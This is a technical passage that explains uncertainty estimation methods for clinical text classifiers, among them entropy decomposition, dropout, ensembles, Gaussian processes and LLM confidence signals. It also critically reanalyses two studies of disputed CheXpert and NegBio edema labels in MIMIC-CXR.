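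A developer can use a model's confidence to find random label errors. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, a label is probably wrong if a model trained on noisy data has low confidence in it. This check misses systematic errors from a labeling rule, because every similar report has the same wrong label and the model has high confidence in that label. A referral system that sent only low-confidence reports to a reviewer would miss them too. For the report that denies a fracture, the model would give the wrong label a probability near 100%, so no reviewer would see the report.

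## How a classifier estimates its own uncertainty

Referral depends on a score that ranks predictions by uncertainty. The simplest choice is the probability that the classifier already produces. Other methods run the classifier several times, train several classifiers, or measure how closely a new report resembles the training reports. These methods differ in how much computation they need and in the kind of uncertainty they can detect, and none of them shows whether the training labels were right.

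### One probability from one model

A neural classifier turns a report into one score for each label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for label k. Scores of 0 for positive, 1.39 for uncertain and 0.51 for negative give probabilities of 15%, 60% and 25%, as in the first section's example. This takes one run of one model, so the estimate needs no extra computation.

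The weakness of the softmax probability is that it comes from a single set of weights, when many other sets would have fitted the training labels equally well. Popat and Ive (2023), in *Embracing the uncertainty in human–machine collaboration to support clinical decision-making*, point out that a network can give a patient the opposite diagnosis if the developer changes only the random seed, which determines the starting weights. The softmax probability does not reflect this instability. A probability of 60% may mean that similar reports had mixed labels, or that the training set contained hardly any similar reports.

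### Entropy and its two parts

Predictions from several models for the same report can separate these two cases. The usual measure is entropy, which is 0 when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely (0.69 for two labels and 1.10 for three, with natural logarithms):

H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Suppose M models give the distributions p_1 to p_M, and their average is p̄. Three quantities follow:

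Predictive entropy = H(p̄)

Expected entropy = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

Mutual information = predictive entropy − expected entropy

Expected entropy is the average entropy of the individual models' predictions, and it estimates data uncertainty. Mutual information is the part of the total uncertainty that comes from disagreement between the models, and it estimates model uncertainty. It is zero when all the models give the same probabilities.

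| Four models' probability of edema | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

The average and the predictive entropy are the same in both rows, but the reports need different responses. In the top row, every model has learned that such wording goes with edema about half the time, so a reviewer would need information beyond the text. In the bottom row, the models have learned conflicting rules, and a clinician may be able to settle the question from the same text. Sharma, Patel and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models*. They consider further tests suitable for a patient whose symptoms fit several diagnoses, and referral suitable for a case the model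 is not equipped to judge.

Entropy does not account for the costs of errors. It is highest at 50%, but if the decision threshold is 10%, a patient at 50% is an easy case because acting is clearly better. The hard case is a patient near 10%, where entropy is only 0.33 nats. If four models give probabilities of 4%, 6%, 14% and 16%, their mutual information is 0.015 nats, which looks negligible even though two of the models are below the threshold and two are above it. A system with a known threshold should therefore also check whether the models fall on both sides of it.

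### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same report through the network many times, with different units switched off each time:

p̄ = (1/T) Σ_t p(y | x, θ_t)

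Here T is the number of runs and θ_t is the set of weights that remain active in run t. The T outputs replace those of the separate models in the entropy formulas. The developer trains only one network, but each report requires T runs instead of one.

All the versions come from the same trained network, so they can agree on a report that a separately trained network would classify differently. How much they disagree also depends on the dropout rate, which the developer chooses. Popat and Ive switched off 20% of the units before the final layer of one of their networks, because higher rates hurt its performance.

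In *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, Chen, Javadi and colleagues (2022) used a model trained on heart tracings from another source to label 84,614 ten-second recordings from intensive care patients for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They then trained new models on those labels. Besides Monte Carlo dropout, they tried blanking out a random 10% of each signal, repeating this several times and averaging the predictions, which estimates data uncertainty. Measured against physicians' labels, the resulting models had an F1 of 0.64 to 0.67 and an ECE of 0.05 to 0.07, an improvement in both accuracy and calibration. A model that labels heart tracings probably makes different mistakes from one that labels text.

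To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averages their predictions. Liu and colleagues used five networks, each with three hidden layers of 200 units. They also trained them on inputs slightly altered to mislead them, which is meant to make the networks more robust. Separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions, so an ensemble can reveal disagreement that dropout misses. An ensemble of five requires five rounds of training and five predictions per report, which is little computation for networks of this size but a considerable amount for a large language model.

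Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble is a Bayesian method, because nobody specifies a prior (assumptions about the weights before training). Popat and Ive treat it as an approximate Bayesian method. For clinical use, the more important limitation is that every model in the ensemble is trained on the same labels.

### Sparse Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process doesn't have a fixed set of weights. It is a probability distribution over functions, in this case functions that turn a report into a score for each label. Its input is a vector, a list of numbers that represents the report. A kernel measures how similar two reports are, and the model assumes that similar reports have similar scores. Liu and colleagues used the radial basis function kernel:

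k(x, x′) = s² exp(−½ Σ_d (x_d − x′_d)² / ℓ_d²)

The similarity is s² for identical reports and falls towards zero as their vectors move apart. The model learns a separate length scale ℓ_d for each position d in the vector. A large length scale means that differences in that position have little effect on the similarity.

The uncertainty calculation is easiest to see in regression, where the labels are plain numbers. The variance of the score for a new report x* is

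variance(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

K contains the similarities between all pairs of training reports, k* contains the similarities between the new report and each training report, and σ² is the noise in the labels. If there is only one training report, its label has no noise, and s² = 1, the variance is 1 minus the squared similarity between that report and the new one. A new report with a similarity of 0.9 has a variance of 0.19, and one with a similarity of 0.1 has a variance of 0.99.

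For classification, the model approximates its prediction by averaging the probabilities over the range of plausible scores, so a high variance makes the prediction less confident. With two classes, a score of 2 means a probability of 88% if the score is exact, but only about 72% if its standard deviation is 3. A report unlike anything in the training set should have a high variance and therefore get a less confident prediction.

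The main obstacle is the amount of computation. Liu and colleagues had about 52,700 training reports, so K would have about 2.8 billion entries, and the time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of reports. A sparse Gaussian process replaces the full set with a few inducing points, which are artificial reference reports whose positions are learned during training. Using 300 inducing points cuts the computation roughly 30,000-fold. Variational inference fits these points by adjusting a simple distribution for their scores to explain the training labels well, with a penalty for departing too far from the initial assumptions.

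Using few inducing points may make rare wordings harder to distinguish, and Liu and colleagues list their use of 300 points and a single kernel as limitations. They still found that their Gaussian process was less confident than the other models on reports where CheXpert and NegBio disagree.

The uncertainty estimate also depends on what information the vector preserves. Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and represented each report by the average of its word vectors. "No edema, possible pneumonia" and "no pneumonia, possible edema" contain the same words, so they have the same vector. No kernel can distinguish them, and neither could the ensemble in the study, which used the same input.

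### What the signals reveal about labels

The variance formula contains no labels, so labels can affect the variance only through the kernel's settings. A hundred similar reports with the same wrong label therefore reduce the variance as much as a hundred with the right one.

The same problem affects dropout and ensembles. The next table assumes that four models have learned how often the labeller marks each wording positive, except for the rare wording, where they disagree because they have too few examples.

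| Wording and labels | Edema present | Models' probability of edema | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous, correct labels | 50% | 50% from all four | 0.69 | 0 |
| Clear denial, 10% of labels flipped at random | 0% | 10% from all four | 0.33 | 0 |
| Rare denial, few training examples | 0% | 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Clear denial, always labelled positive | 0% | 99% from all four | 0.06 | 0 |

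Random label errors increase expected entropy, so they look like ambiguity in the notes. Systematic errors produce the lowest entropy in the table. Ensemble members trained on the same systematic error will agree on it, so their agreement is not evidence that the label was right.

An ensemble may still reveal random errors that its members have memorised. Nakkiran and Bansal's network, for example, repeated memorised errors on new photographs. If networks trained from different random seeds repeated them on different photographs, their disagreement would reveal the errors.

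Training some ensemble members on CheXpert's labels and others on NegBio's would also create disagreement. Running both labellers on the report gives the same warning with less computation, but neither approach detects a mistake that the labellers share. A second model would be more useful if it learned from a source with unrelated errors, such as diagnosis codes or a small set of trusted labels.

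### A comparison on medical texts

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) compared uncertainty scores on eight datasets. The tasks included predicting deaths from hospital notes, assigning diagnosis codes, classifying outpatient visits, and detecting depression and anxiety in essays, social media posts and clinical descriptions. Each score was used to rank a model's predictions by doubtfulness, and the model withheld the most doubtful ones. A score was good if the remaining predictions contained few errors.

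The team tested scores based on softmax probabilities, Monte Carlo dropout with mutual information, and measures of how far a text lies from the training texts. They also introduced HUQ-2, which combines scores for data uncertainty and model uncertainty, and present it as the new state of the art for this task.

Mutual information and softmax entropy are worth combining because each can detect uncertainty that the other misses. When four models all give a report a probability of 50%, mutual information is zero, so a system that used it alone would treat this prediction as one of the safest, although it is wrong half the time. Softmax entropy is low when a single model happens to give an unfamiliar report 95%, even though other models might disagree.

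These results depend only on ranking, so they don't measure calibration. With two classes, the top probability and the entropy must rank cases by uncertainty in the same order, since both depend only on the distance from 50%. But the study lists different results for them on the mortality task, which is probably an error. It did not test ensembles, Gaussian processes or large language models.

Label quality also varies between tasks. Death is a reliable label, but hospital staff often leave out diagnosis codes. If a model correctly finds a disease that the codes omit, the test counts the finding as an error and penalizes a high confidence score for it.

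### Confidence signals from language models

A large language model can classify notes without training on automatic labels. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the methods for estimating such a model's confidence into three families: token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, and the confidence the model states when asked.

**Token probabilities.** A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. If the prompt lists the labels as lettered options, the probability of the chosen letter is an ordinary softmax probability. Combining the token probabilities of a longer answer can mislead. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a phrase of five tokens. The model was very uncertain about the first token, but the rest were easy to predict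 once it was written, and the average probability was 0.754. If, for example, the first token had a probability of 10% and the other four had 92% each, the average would be 76%, but the probability of the whole phrase would be only 7%.

In **repeated sampling**, the developer asks the model the same question several times and measures how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy groups answers with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. When the answers are fixed labels, this is the entropy of the label counts. Agreement reflects what the model tends to say, which may differ from what is likely in patients. For example, a model told only that a patient has a fever may answer "flu" nearly every time because flu is common in its training data.

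Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of 0.2, a model that gives two labels probabilities of 60% and 40% will pick the first about 88% of the time, so its apparent certainty comes partly from the temperature setting.

**Stated confidence.** The developer asks the model to rate its certainty, usually from 0 to 100. This works with any model and is easy to read, but the number may not match the model's internal probabilities or its accuracy.

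The clearest comparison of stated confidence and token probabilities comes from exam questions. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, although accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 89%. AUROC, here the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.71 to 0.87 for token probabilities. Llama 3.1-70b's answers were correct 96% of the time when their token probability was above the best cut-off (99%) and 59% of the time when it was below. The team chose the cut-off on the same questions, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

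Newer models state their confidence more accurately. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 questions in each of 20 medical specialties. The average ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (90.4% against 88.6%) but more overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of the error is due to chance. A perfectly calibrated model that was 90% confident in every answer would still have an average ECE of about 0.024. The average ECE ranged from 0.041 to 0.141 across specialties, so a model's overall average can hide poor calibration in some of them. Models released since these tests may be better calibrated.

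Ren and colleagues found a different ranking when they replaced multiple-choice questions with open-ended diagnosis. They compared 27 methods on 583 cases and revealed each case in six stages, from 1% of the information to all of it. On two datasets of doctor–patient conversations, stated confidence followed accuracy better than most methods based on token probabilities or repeated sampling. On exam cases, repeated sampling was best at separating correct answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4.1, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was at least 0.98 on all three datasets. However, each correlation is computed from six points, and a model whose confidence rose from 90% to 95% while its accuracy rose from 20% to 70% could have an equally high correlation.

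*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) may explain part of the conflict. It shows that, for the same answers, either token probabilities or stated confidence can look better, depending on the measurement used.

Sharma, Patel and colleagues tested these signals on a task closer to labelling notes. Six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters sorted published case reports into seven diagnostic classes. The table shows averages over the six models, and its last column gives the chance that a wrong prediction looks more uncertain than a correct one.

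| Signal | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 46.4% | 0.333 | 0.760 |
| Stated confidence | 51.9% | 0.157 | 0.695 |
| Agreement across eight rewordings of the prompt | 52.0% | 0.213 | 0.694 |
| Agreement across repeated samples | 76.7% | 0.187 | 0.584 |
| Comparison with simulated cases | 96.0% | 0.032 | 0.923 |

Of the four standard signals, token probabilities were the best at finding errors but the worst calibrated. Repeated sampling gave the most accurate predictions, but its entropy was barely better than chance at identifying the wrong ones, possibly in part because the sampling temperature was 0.2.

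The last row is the team's own method. The model invents case descriptions for each possible diagnosis, and the method favours the diagnoses whose descriptions most resemble the real case. The method takes 15 to 25 seconds per patient, and the team warns that it cannot detect a bias shared by the model that writes the cases and the one that compares them. Its lead is probably exaggerated, because some of the results for the standard methods look wrong. Predictions from one model's token probabilities were right in only 5.4% of cases, when guessing among seven classes would be right in about 14%.

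Tests on real records are scarcer. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 1,664 questions about 183 patients. The best model was right 95.3% of the time, but calibration varied considerably between models. Rewording a question sometimes turned a correct answer into a clinically significant error, so asking a question repeatedly in the same words would miss some unstable answers.

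Stated confidence did worse on radiology reports, where *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found a correlation of at most 0.124 between confidence and accuracy. Grok rated its confidence 10 out of 10 on 69.2% of answers, and GPT-4o mini rated its confidence 9 on 84.0%. Prompts can also raise confidence without a matching gain in reliability. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, models read descriptions of epileptic seizures, and adding worked examples to the prompt raised an entropy-based confidence score by about 14%. Combining several answers raised it by 35%, as expected from a technique designed to reduce randomness, but high confidence still did not guarantee a correct answer.

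For automatic labels, the most useful property of a language model may be that it makes different mistakes from the rules. If CheXpert misreads the denial of a fracture, an ensemble trained on its labels will confidently predict the fracture, and none of the ensemble's own signals will flag the error. A language model that reads the sentence correctly would give a different label. Judging by Du and colleagues' test, a language model should catch many misread denials but would be a weaker check on hedged reports. The check also loses most of its value if the same language model produced the training labels.

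## What the tests on disputed radiology reports found

A useful uncertainty estimate should probably be higher for reports that two labellers read differently. Two studies tested this on the 65,833 MIMIC-CXR reports with an edema label, using models trained only on CheXpert's labels. Liu and colleagues concluded that a sparse Gaussian process gives better uncertainty estimates than a random forest or a deep ensemble. Manzo and Ive found a correlation of 0.85 between their model's uncertainty and CheXpert's "uncertain" label. Both results look weaker after a closer look at the labels used for training and scoring.

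### What the labellers disagree about

The table splits the reports by whether the labellers agree. The last two rows are the totals Manzo and Ive list for each labeller, minus the agreed labels.

| Reports | Positive | Uncertain | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labellers agree | 26,455 | 11,781 | 25,246 | 63,482 |
| Disputed, CheXpert's label | 563 | 1,393 | 395 | 2,351 |
| Disputed, NegBio's label | 560 | 794 | 997 | 2,351 |

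In 93% of the disputed reports, the labellers differed on whether the report expresses doubt. CheXpert alone labelled 1,393 reports "uncertain", and NegBio alone did so for 794. One labeller marked the remaining 164 reports positive and the other marked them negative.

The labellers are also more alike in this collection than usual. They normally find mentions of a disease by different methods, but Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) explain in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* that they ran NegBio with CheXpert's phrases to label these reports. The two programs therefore differ only in how they handle negation and doubt, although Liu and colleagues write that they also found mentions by different methods here. If a phrase on the list wrongly matches something other than edema, both programs make the same mistake, and the report may well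 be counted among the agreed ones.

### Three models and two sets of answers

Liu and colleagues used 80% of the reports for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing. They scored the disputed test reports, about 235 of them, once against CheXpert's labels and once against NegBio's. As a control, they drew a sample of the same size from reports on which the labellers agreed. They repeated the whole procedure with a second random split and averaged the results.

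The Gaussian process and the ensemble are the ones described in the previous section. The random forest averages the votes of 300 decision trees, each of which sorts reports by a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. The team recalibrated the forest's probabilities but not those of the other two models.

| Model | Agreed: accuracy | Agreed: log loss | Disputed, CheXpert's labels: accuracy | Log loss | Disputed, NegBio's labels: accuracy | Log loss |
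|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 81.6% | 0.293 | 51.9% | 0.634 | 29.4% | 1.234 |
| Random forest | 79.5% | 0.316 | 57.9% | 0.598 | 27.1% | 1.451 |
| Deep ensemble | 84.0% | 0.269 | 46.8% | 0.691 | 26.3% | 1.281 |

Each model performs best in one of the three comparisons. Liu and colleagues give most weight to the last, where the Gaussian process comes first, because they regard NegBio's labels as a test of whether a model generalises beyond its training data. In their interpretation, the random forest has overfitted to CheXpert's labelling patterns and the ensemble performs poorly with noisy labels.

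The last comparison uses the same reports as the one before it but scores the predictions against different labels. CheXpert and NegBio label each disputed report differently, so a prediction can match at most one of them. The team trained all three models to copy CheXpert, and a model that did so perfectly would score 0% against NegBio on these reports. A higher score means that the model departs from its training labels in NegBio's direction more often, which could reflect good judgement or just a failure to learn CheXpert's rules. The Gaussian process matched CheXpert on 51.9% of the disputed reports, NegBio on 29.4% and neither on 18.7%.

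Always giving the same answer would be more accurate than any of the three models. CheXpert labelled 63% of the disputed test reports uncertain, so always answering "uncertain" would match its labels more often than any model did. NegBio labelled 63% of them negative, so always answering "negative" would match its labels about twice as often as any model did. But NegBio labelled only 42% of all disputed reports negative. That gap is too wide to be chance in a sample of this size, so either the test set is unusual or one of the figures is wrong.

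The differences between the models are also small. The Gaussian process beats the ensemble by 3.1 points against NegBio's labels, or about seven of 235 reports. The ensemble's 2.4-point lead on the agreed reports is equally fragile. But agreed reports make up 96% of the collection, and if the test had contained agreed and disputed reports in the same proportions as the collection, the ensemble would have had the lowest log loss with either labeller's labels. Its log loss would have been 0.284 with CheXpert's labels and 0.305 with NegBio's, compared with 0.305 and 0.327 for the Gaussian process.

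### Worse than guessing

All three models have a log loss above 1.10 when scored against NegBio's labels. That is worse than a program that gives each of the three classes a probability of one third, which has a log loss of ln 3, or 1.10.

This comparison depends on the base of the logarithm, which Liu and colleagues don't state. Their code would show it, but a footnote in the published article still says they will release the code "upon acceptance". The results rule out base 2, in which guessing would have a loss of 1.58 and all three models would do better. The probabilities that a model gives to a report's two conflicting labels add up to at most 1, so in base 2 the two losses must add up to at least 2, the value when each label gets 50%. The Gaussian process's losses add up to only 0.634 + 1.234 = 1.87.

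Natural logarithms are possible but barely consistent with the confidence levels the team reports, and base 10 fits more easily. With base 10, guessing would score 0.48, and the models would do worse than guessing on the disputed reports with CheXpert's labels as well.

A high loss means only that a model gave a low probability to the label it was scored against. Liu and colleagues interpret the high losses on disputed reports as a sign that the models represent their uncertainty correctly, but a model that was 99% sure of CheXpert's label would also have a high loss when scored against NegBio's.

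The sum of the two losses is a fairer test of whether a model hedges between the labellers, because it is lowest when the model gives each label 50%. By this measure the Gaussian process is indeed the best of the three, with 1.87 against 1.97 for the ensemble and 2.05 for the forest. The lowest possible sum is 1.39, using natural logarithms. A program could reach it without machine learning by running both labellers on the report and splitting the probability evenly when they disagree.

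It is also unclear why the Gaussian process was less confident than the ensemble. The team trained it for two passes through the data and the ensemble for ten, and longer training can make a network more confident. The team might have found a smaller difference if it had varied the length of training.

### Confidence on missed and found reports

Liu and colleagues also compared how confident the models were when they missed a report that the labeller had marked positive or uncertain and when they found one. A good model should be less confident in its misses. The disputed reports in this table have NegBio's labels.

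| Reports | Model | Positive, missed | Positive, found | Uncertain, missed | Uncertain, found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Gaussian process | 64.7% | 79.7% | 63.8% | 75.2% |
| Agreed | Random forest | 65.7% | 77.4% | 66.1% | 73.0% |
| Agreed | Deep ensemble | 62.4% | 78.0% | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Disputed | Gaussian process | 56.5% (one report) | 71.1% | 80.0% | 60.5% |
| Disputed | Random forest | 40.8% (one report) | 68.0% | 85.7% | None found |
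| Disputed | Deep ensemble | 69.4% | 67.0% | 87.6% | 31.8% |

On the agreed reports, the gap between found and missed reports suggests that the Gaussian process is not better balanced than the ensemble, although the team says it is. For positive reports, the gap is 15.6 points for the ensemble and 15.0 for the Gaussian process. For uncertain reports, it is 19.4 and 11.4.

The disputed reports support far fewer conclusions. For positive labels, the Gaussian process and the random forest each missed one report, and they missed different ones, so the random forest's lower confidence there isn't meaningful, as the team acknowledges. For uncertain labels, every model with confidence figures for both its misses and the reports it found was more confident in its misses. A system that referred the least confident predictions to a reviewer would therefore tend to refer the correct ones and keep the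 misses.

Those confident misses may not be mistakes, though. If NegBio labels a disputed report uncertain, CheXpert must have labeled it positive or negative, and a model trained on CheXpert's labels will tend to predict the same label. When Manzo and Ive looked at disputed reports on which their own model was confident, several were the "borderline" reports from the first section, which plainly deny edema, so the confidence was justified. Without clinicians' labels, nobody can tell how many of the misses in the table are also justified.

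The table's figure of 31.8% for the ensemble's confidence is impossible. It is an average of the highest of three probabilities that add up to 100%, and the highest can't be below 33.3%. A likely explanation is that the ensemble found no such reports in one of the two runs and the team averaged in a zero. In the same column, the preprint has a zero for the random forest where the journal version has a dash.

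### The calibration appendix

The only check of calibration is a reliability diagram in the appendix, and it covers only the agreed reports. All three models' curves are close to the diagonal, and the random forest's is the closest. The paper does not report a calibration error value.

In the preprint, Liu and colleagues say the Gaussian process and the ensemble are slightly less well calibrated than the forest on these reports because they generalise better across labellers and overfit less. In the journal version, they keep this explanation for the Gaussian process but attribute the ensemble's errors to the poor calibration of neural networks in general. Neither version has a reliability diagram for the disputed reports, which is where better generalisation would have to appear. A simpler explanation is that only the forest was recalibrated.

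Even a perfect diagram would only have shown agreement with the labellers, and not how many of the patients had edema.

### Reports without word order

CheXpert's label is a fixed function of the report's text, so a model that sees the full text could in principle copy it almost perfectly. Manzo and Ive cite CheXpert++, a version of BERT that matches CheXpert's labels about 99.8% of the time. The three models in the first study reached only 80% to 84%, even on the reports where the labellers agree.

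The main reason is probably the input, because averaging word vectors loses the order of the words. Reports also average about 43 words, so a single "no" barely changes the averaged vector.

An example in the appendix fits this explanation. The report describes lung markings as suggestive of edema, then notes no definite consolidation and no pneumothorax. Both labellers marked edema positive, but the model predicted negative. A reader given the same words in random order might make the same mistake. A second example, from the disputed reports, also suggests mild edema and denies something else.

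Much of the uncertainty in this study may therefore come from information that the team removed before training. This is a kind of data uncertainty, but it doesn't reflect any doubt the radiologist had, and a model that reads whole sentences would not have it. Liu and colleagues list the simple word vectors as a limitation and recommend a comparison with transformers, the family of models that includes BERT.

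### BERT and the coin flips

Manzo and Ive used BERT, which represents each word in context. They estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and with a deep ensemble, using ten predictions per report for each method. Their main measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average prediction.

They tried three ways of converting the uncertain labels to yes or no: all positive, all negative, and half of each, chosen at random. They then calculated the correlation between entropy and each of three yes-or-no variables: whether the two labellers' converted labels differ, whether CheXpert's original label was "uncertain", and whether NegBio's was. The table gives the results with dropout. The ensemble's correlations were all within 0.1 of these.

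| Uncertain labels become | Accuracy against CheXpert's converted labels | Correlation with labeller disagreement | Correlation with CheXpert's "uncertain" | Correlation with NegBio's "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative at random | 88.7% | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| All positive | 98.2% | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| All negative | 96.8% | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Manzo and Ive preferred the random conversion because its uncertainty estimates came closest to what they call human or linguistic uncertainty. They considered its lower accuracy an acceptable tradeoff.

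Most of the correlation, however, comes from the random conversion. When hedged wording is labeled positive or negative at random with equal odds, a model learns a probability near 50% for it, where entropy is highest. In the other reports the labels follow the text, so BERT can learn probabilities near 0% or 100%, where entropy is close to zero. High entropy then just marks the reports that CheXpert labeled uncertain.

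One can calculate the correlations for a hypothetical model that only copies CheXpert, assigning a probability of 50% to every report CheXpert labels uncertain and predicting all others with complete confidence.

| Correlation of entropy with | Manzo and Ive's model | Perfect copy of CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller disagreement after random conversion | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| CheXpert's "uncertain" label | 0.85 | 1.00 |
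| NegBio's "uncertain" label | 0.77 | 0.89 |

The real model's correlations are all about 87% of the copy's, as one would expect of a slightly imperfect copy. The copy contains no information about edema or doctors' doubts beyond CheXpert's rules, so a correlation of 0.85 is not evidence that the model has learned anything more.

The conversion also produced most of the disagreement that the model seemed to detect. The labellers originally disagreed on 3.6% of reports, but the figure rose to 10.8% after Manzo and Ive randomly converted each labeller's uncertain labels to positive or negative. Both labellers had called 11,781 reports uncertain. Because their labels were converted independently, about half of these reports, or 5,890, became disagreements, which make up about 82% of the roughly 7,150 total. The rest come from reports on which the labellers originally disagreed. Of those original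 disagreements, only the 164 between positive and negative were certain to remain after the conversion.

### Accuracy under random labels

Replacing uncertain labels with coin flips also limits accuracy, because no model can predict the flips and any model will be wrong on about half of those reports. CheXpert labels 20% of all the reports uncertain, which caps accuracy at about 90%. In the test set the share is 22.6% and the cap is 88.7%. BERT reached 88.1%, so it was nearly perfect on the reports whose labels it could learn.

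Manzo and Ive worry about the model's 84% recall on the test set, because missing a patient with edema can be dangerous. These misses are also mostly an artefact of the labelling. CheXpert called 683 reports positive and 289 uncertain, and the model predicted about 720 positives. It seems to have placed most of the uncertain reports just below 50% and so predicted no edema for them, but about half of them had been labelled positive by chance. Lowering the threshold to 40%, as Manzo and Ive suggest, would probably find these cases, but only by predicting edema for nearly all the uncertain reports.

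They also scored the model against NegBio's converted labels, and its accuracy was only about one point lower, at 87.3%. But the two labellers agree on about 96% of the test reports, so a model that copies one of them would score almost as well against the other. The small drop is therefore weak evidence for their claim that the model generalises to labels from a different source. Liu and colleagues ran a harder test, on the disputed reports alone, and their models failed it.

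The main problem for a clinician is that the 50% is arbitrary. The model would assign the hedged reports a probability of about 50% whether clinicians would find edema in 20% of them or in 70%. In either case, a clinician using a decision threshold of 10% would act on all of these reports. A clinician using a threshold of 60% would act on none, which would be wrong if the true figure were 70%.

### Variation between predictions

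Besides entropy, Manzo and Ive used the standard deviation of the ten predictions for each report to estimate model uncertainty. With the random conversion, its correlation with CheXpert's uncertain label was 0.54 for dropout and 0.23 for the ensemble. They concluded that dropout captures human uncertainty better than the ensemble does.

The curve that converts a classifier's scores to probabilities could also explain part of this, because the same small change in score moves the probability much further near 50% than near the extremes. If dropout shifts the score by 0.2, a probability of 50% changes by about 5 points and a probability of 98% by only about 0.4. A model that has learned to output 50% on hedged reports will therefore show more variation in its probabilities on them, even if its scores vary no more than on other reports. Comparing the spread of the scores instead of the probabilities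 would remove this effect.

The ensemble of separately trained networks varied more overall than dropout, with an average standard deviation of 0.061 against 0.037. Most of the difference was on reports where the labellers agree. This could mean that the ensemble detects real instability that dropout misses, but the study has no labels that could confirm it.

### What remains without the coin flips

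Converting every uncertain label to positive is the cleaner experiment. BERT learns to classify hedged wording as positive with high confidence, and its entropy has no relation to CheXpert's uncertain label. Manzo and Ive describe the correlations under this conversion as practically nonexistent, which is accurate for the uncertain labels but understates the correlation of 0.21 with labeller disagreement.

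A correlation with a rare event is low even when the event makes a large difference. After this conversion, the labellers disagree on only about 1,390 reports, or 2.1% of the total, so a correlation of 0.21 means that the average entropy of the disputed reports is about 1.4 standard deviations above that of the rest. For the random conversion, the correlation of 0.55 corresponds to a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations. So a model trained only on CheXpert's labels, with no random labels to make it uncertain, was still noticeably less certain about the reports on which NegBio disagreed.

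This is probably the best support in either study for Liu and colleagues' idea that uncertainty should rise where labellers conflict. The effect was weaker when uncertain labels were converted to negative (a correlation of 0.10, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations). The correlations were calculated on the training and validation reports, and Manzo and Ive don't make clear whether each model predicted only reports it had not been trained on. The most likely cause of the correlations is unusual wording, which makes both rule-based programs and trained models less reliable. It is unknown whether clinicians would also hesitate over those reports.

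### Clinicians' labels for the same collection

Johnson and colleagues checked the automatic labels against 687 reports that a radiologist with eight years of experience had labelled by hand, following CheXpert's guidelines. The table converts their results for edema into approximate numbers of reports.

| Label for edema | Radiologist | CheXpert | CheXpert's labels the radiologist shared | NegBio | NegBio's labels the radiologist shared |
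|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 227 | 284 | 227 | 284 | 227 |
| Negative | 85 | 98 | 70 | 101 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 10 | 48 | 6 | 49 | 5 |

The radiologist agreed with only about one in eight of CheXpert's uncertain labels and one in ten of NegBio's. CheXpert's F1 for recognising doubt about edema was 0.21 in this test, compared with 0.80 when Irvin and colleagues tested it on Stanford reports.

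With only ten uncertain cases and one radiologist, the exact figures are unreliable, but they are low enough to be worrying. Some of the gap may reflect differences in how people use the "uncertain" category. *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, notes that cautious radiologists tend to choose "uncertain" even for findings that are probably present, while others choose "positive". It replaces the single category with a five-step scale that separates "likely present" and "likely absent" from a neutral middle. The radiologist who checked these reports may have counted "probable edema" as positive.

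Another part of the gap comes from the shared phrase list. The radiologist found no mention of edema in about 57 of the 284 reports in which the labellers found one. Johnson and colleagues print a sample report with an uncertain label for edema, although the closest it comes to mentioning edema is "mild vascular congestion". Congestion, in which the blood vessels in the lungs are overfull, can come before edema, but the report's sentence expresses no doubt.

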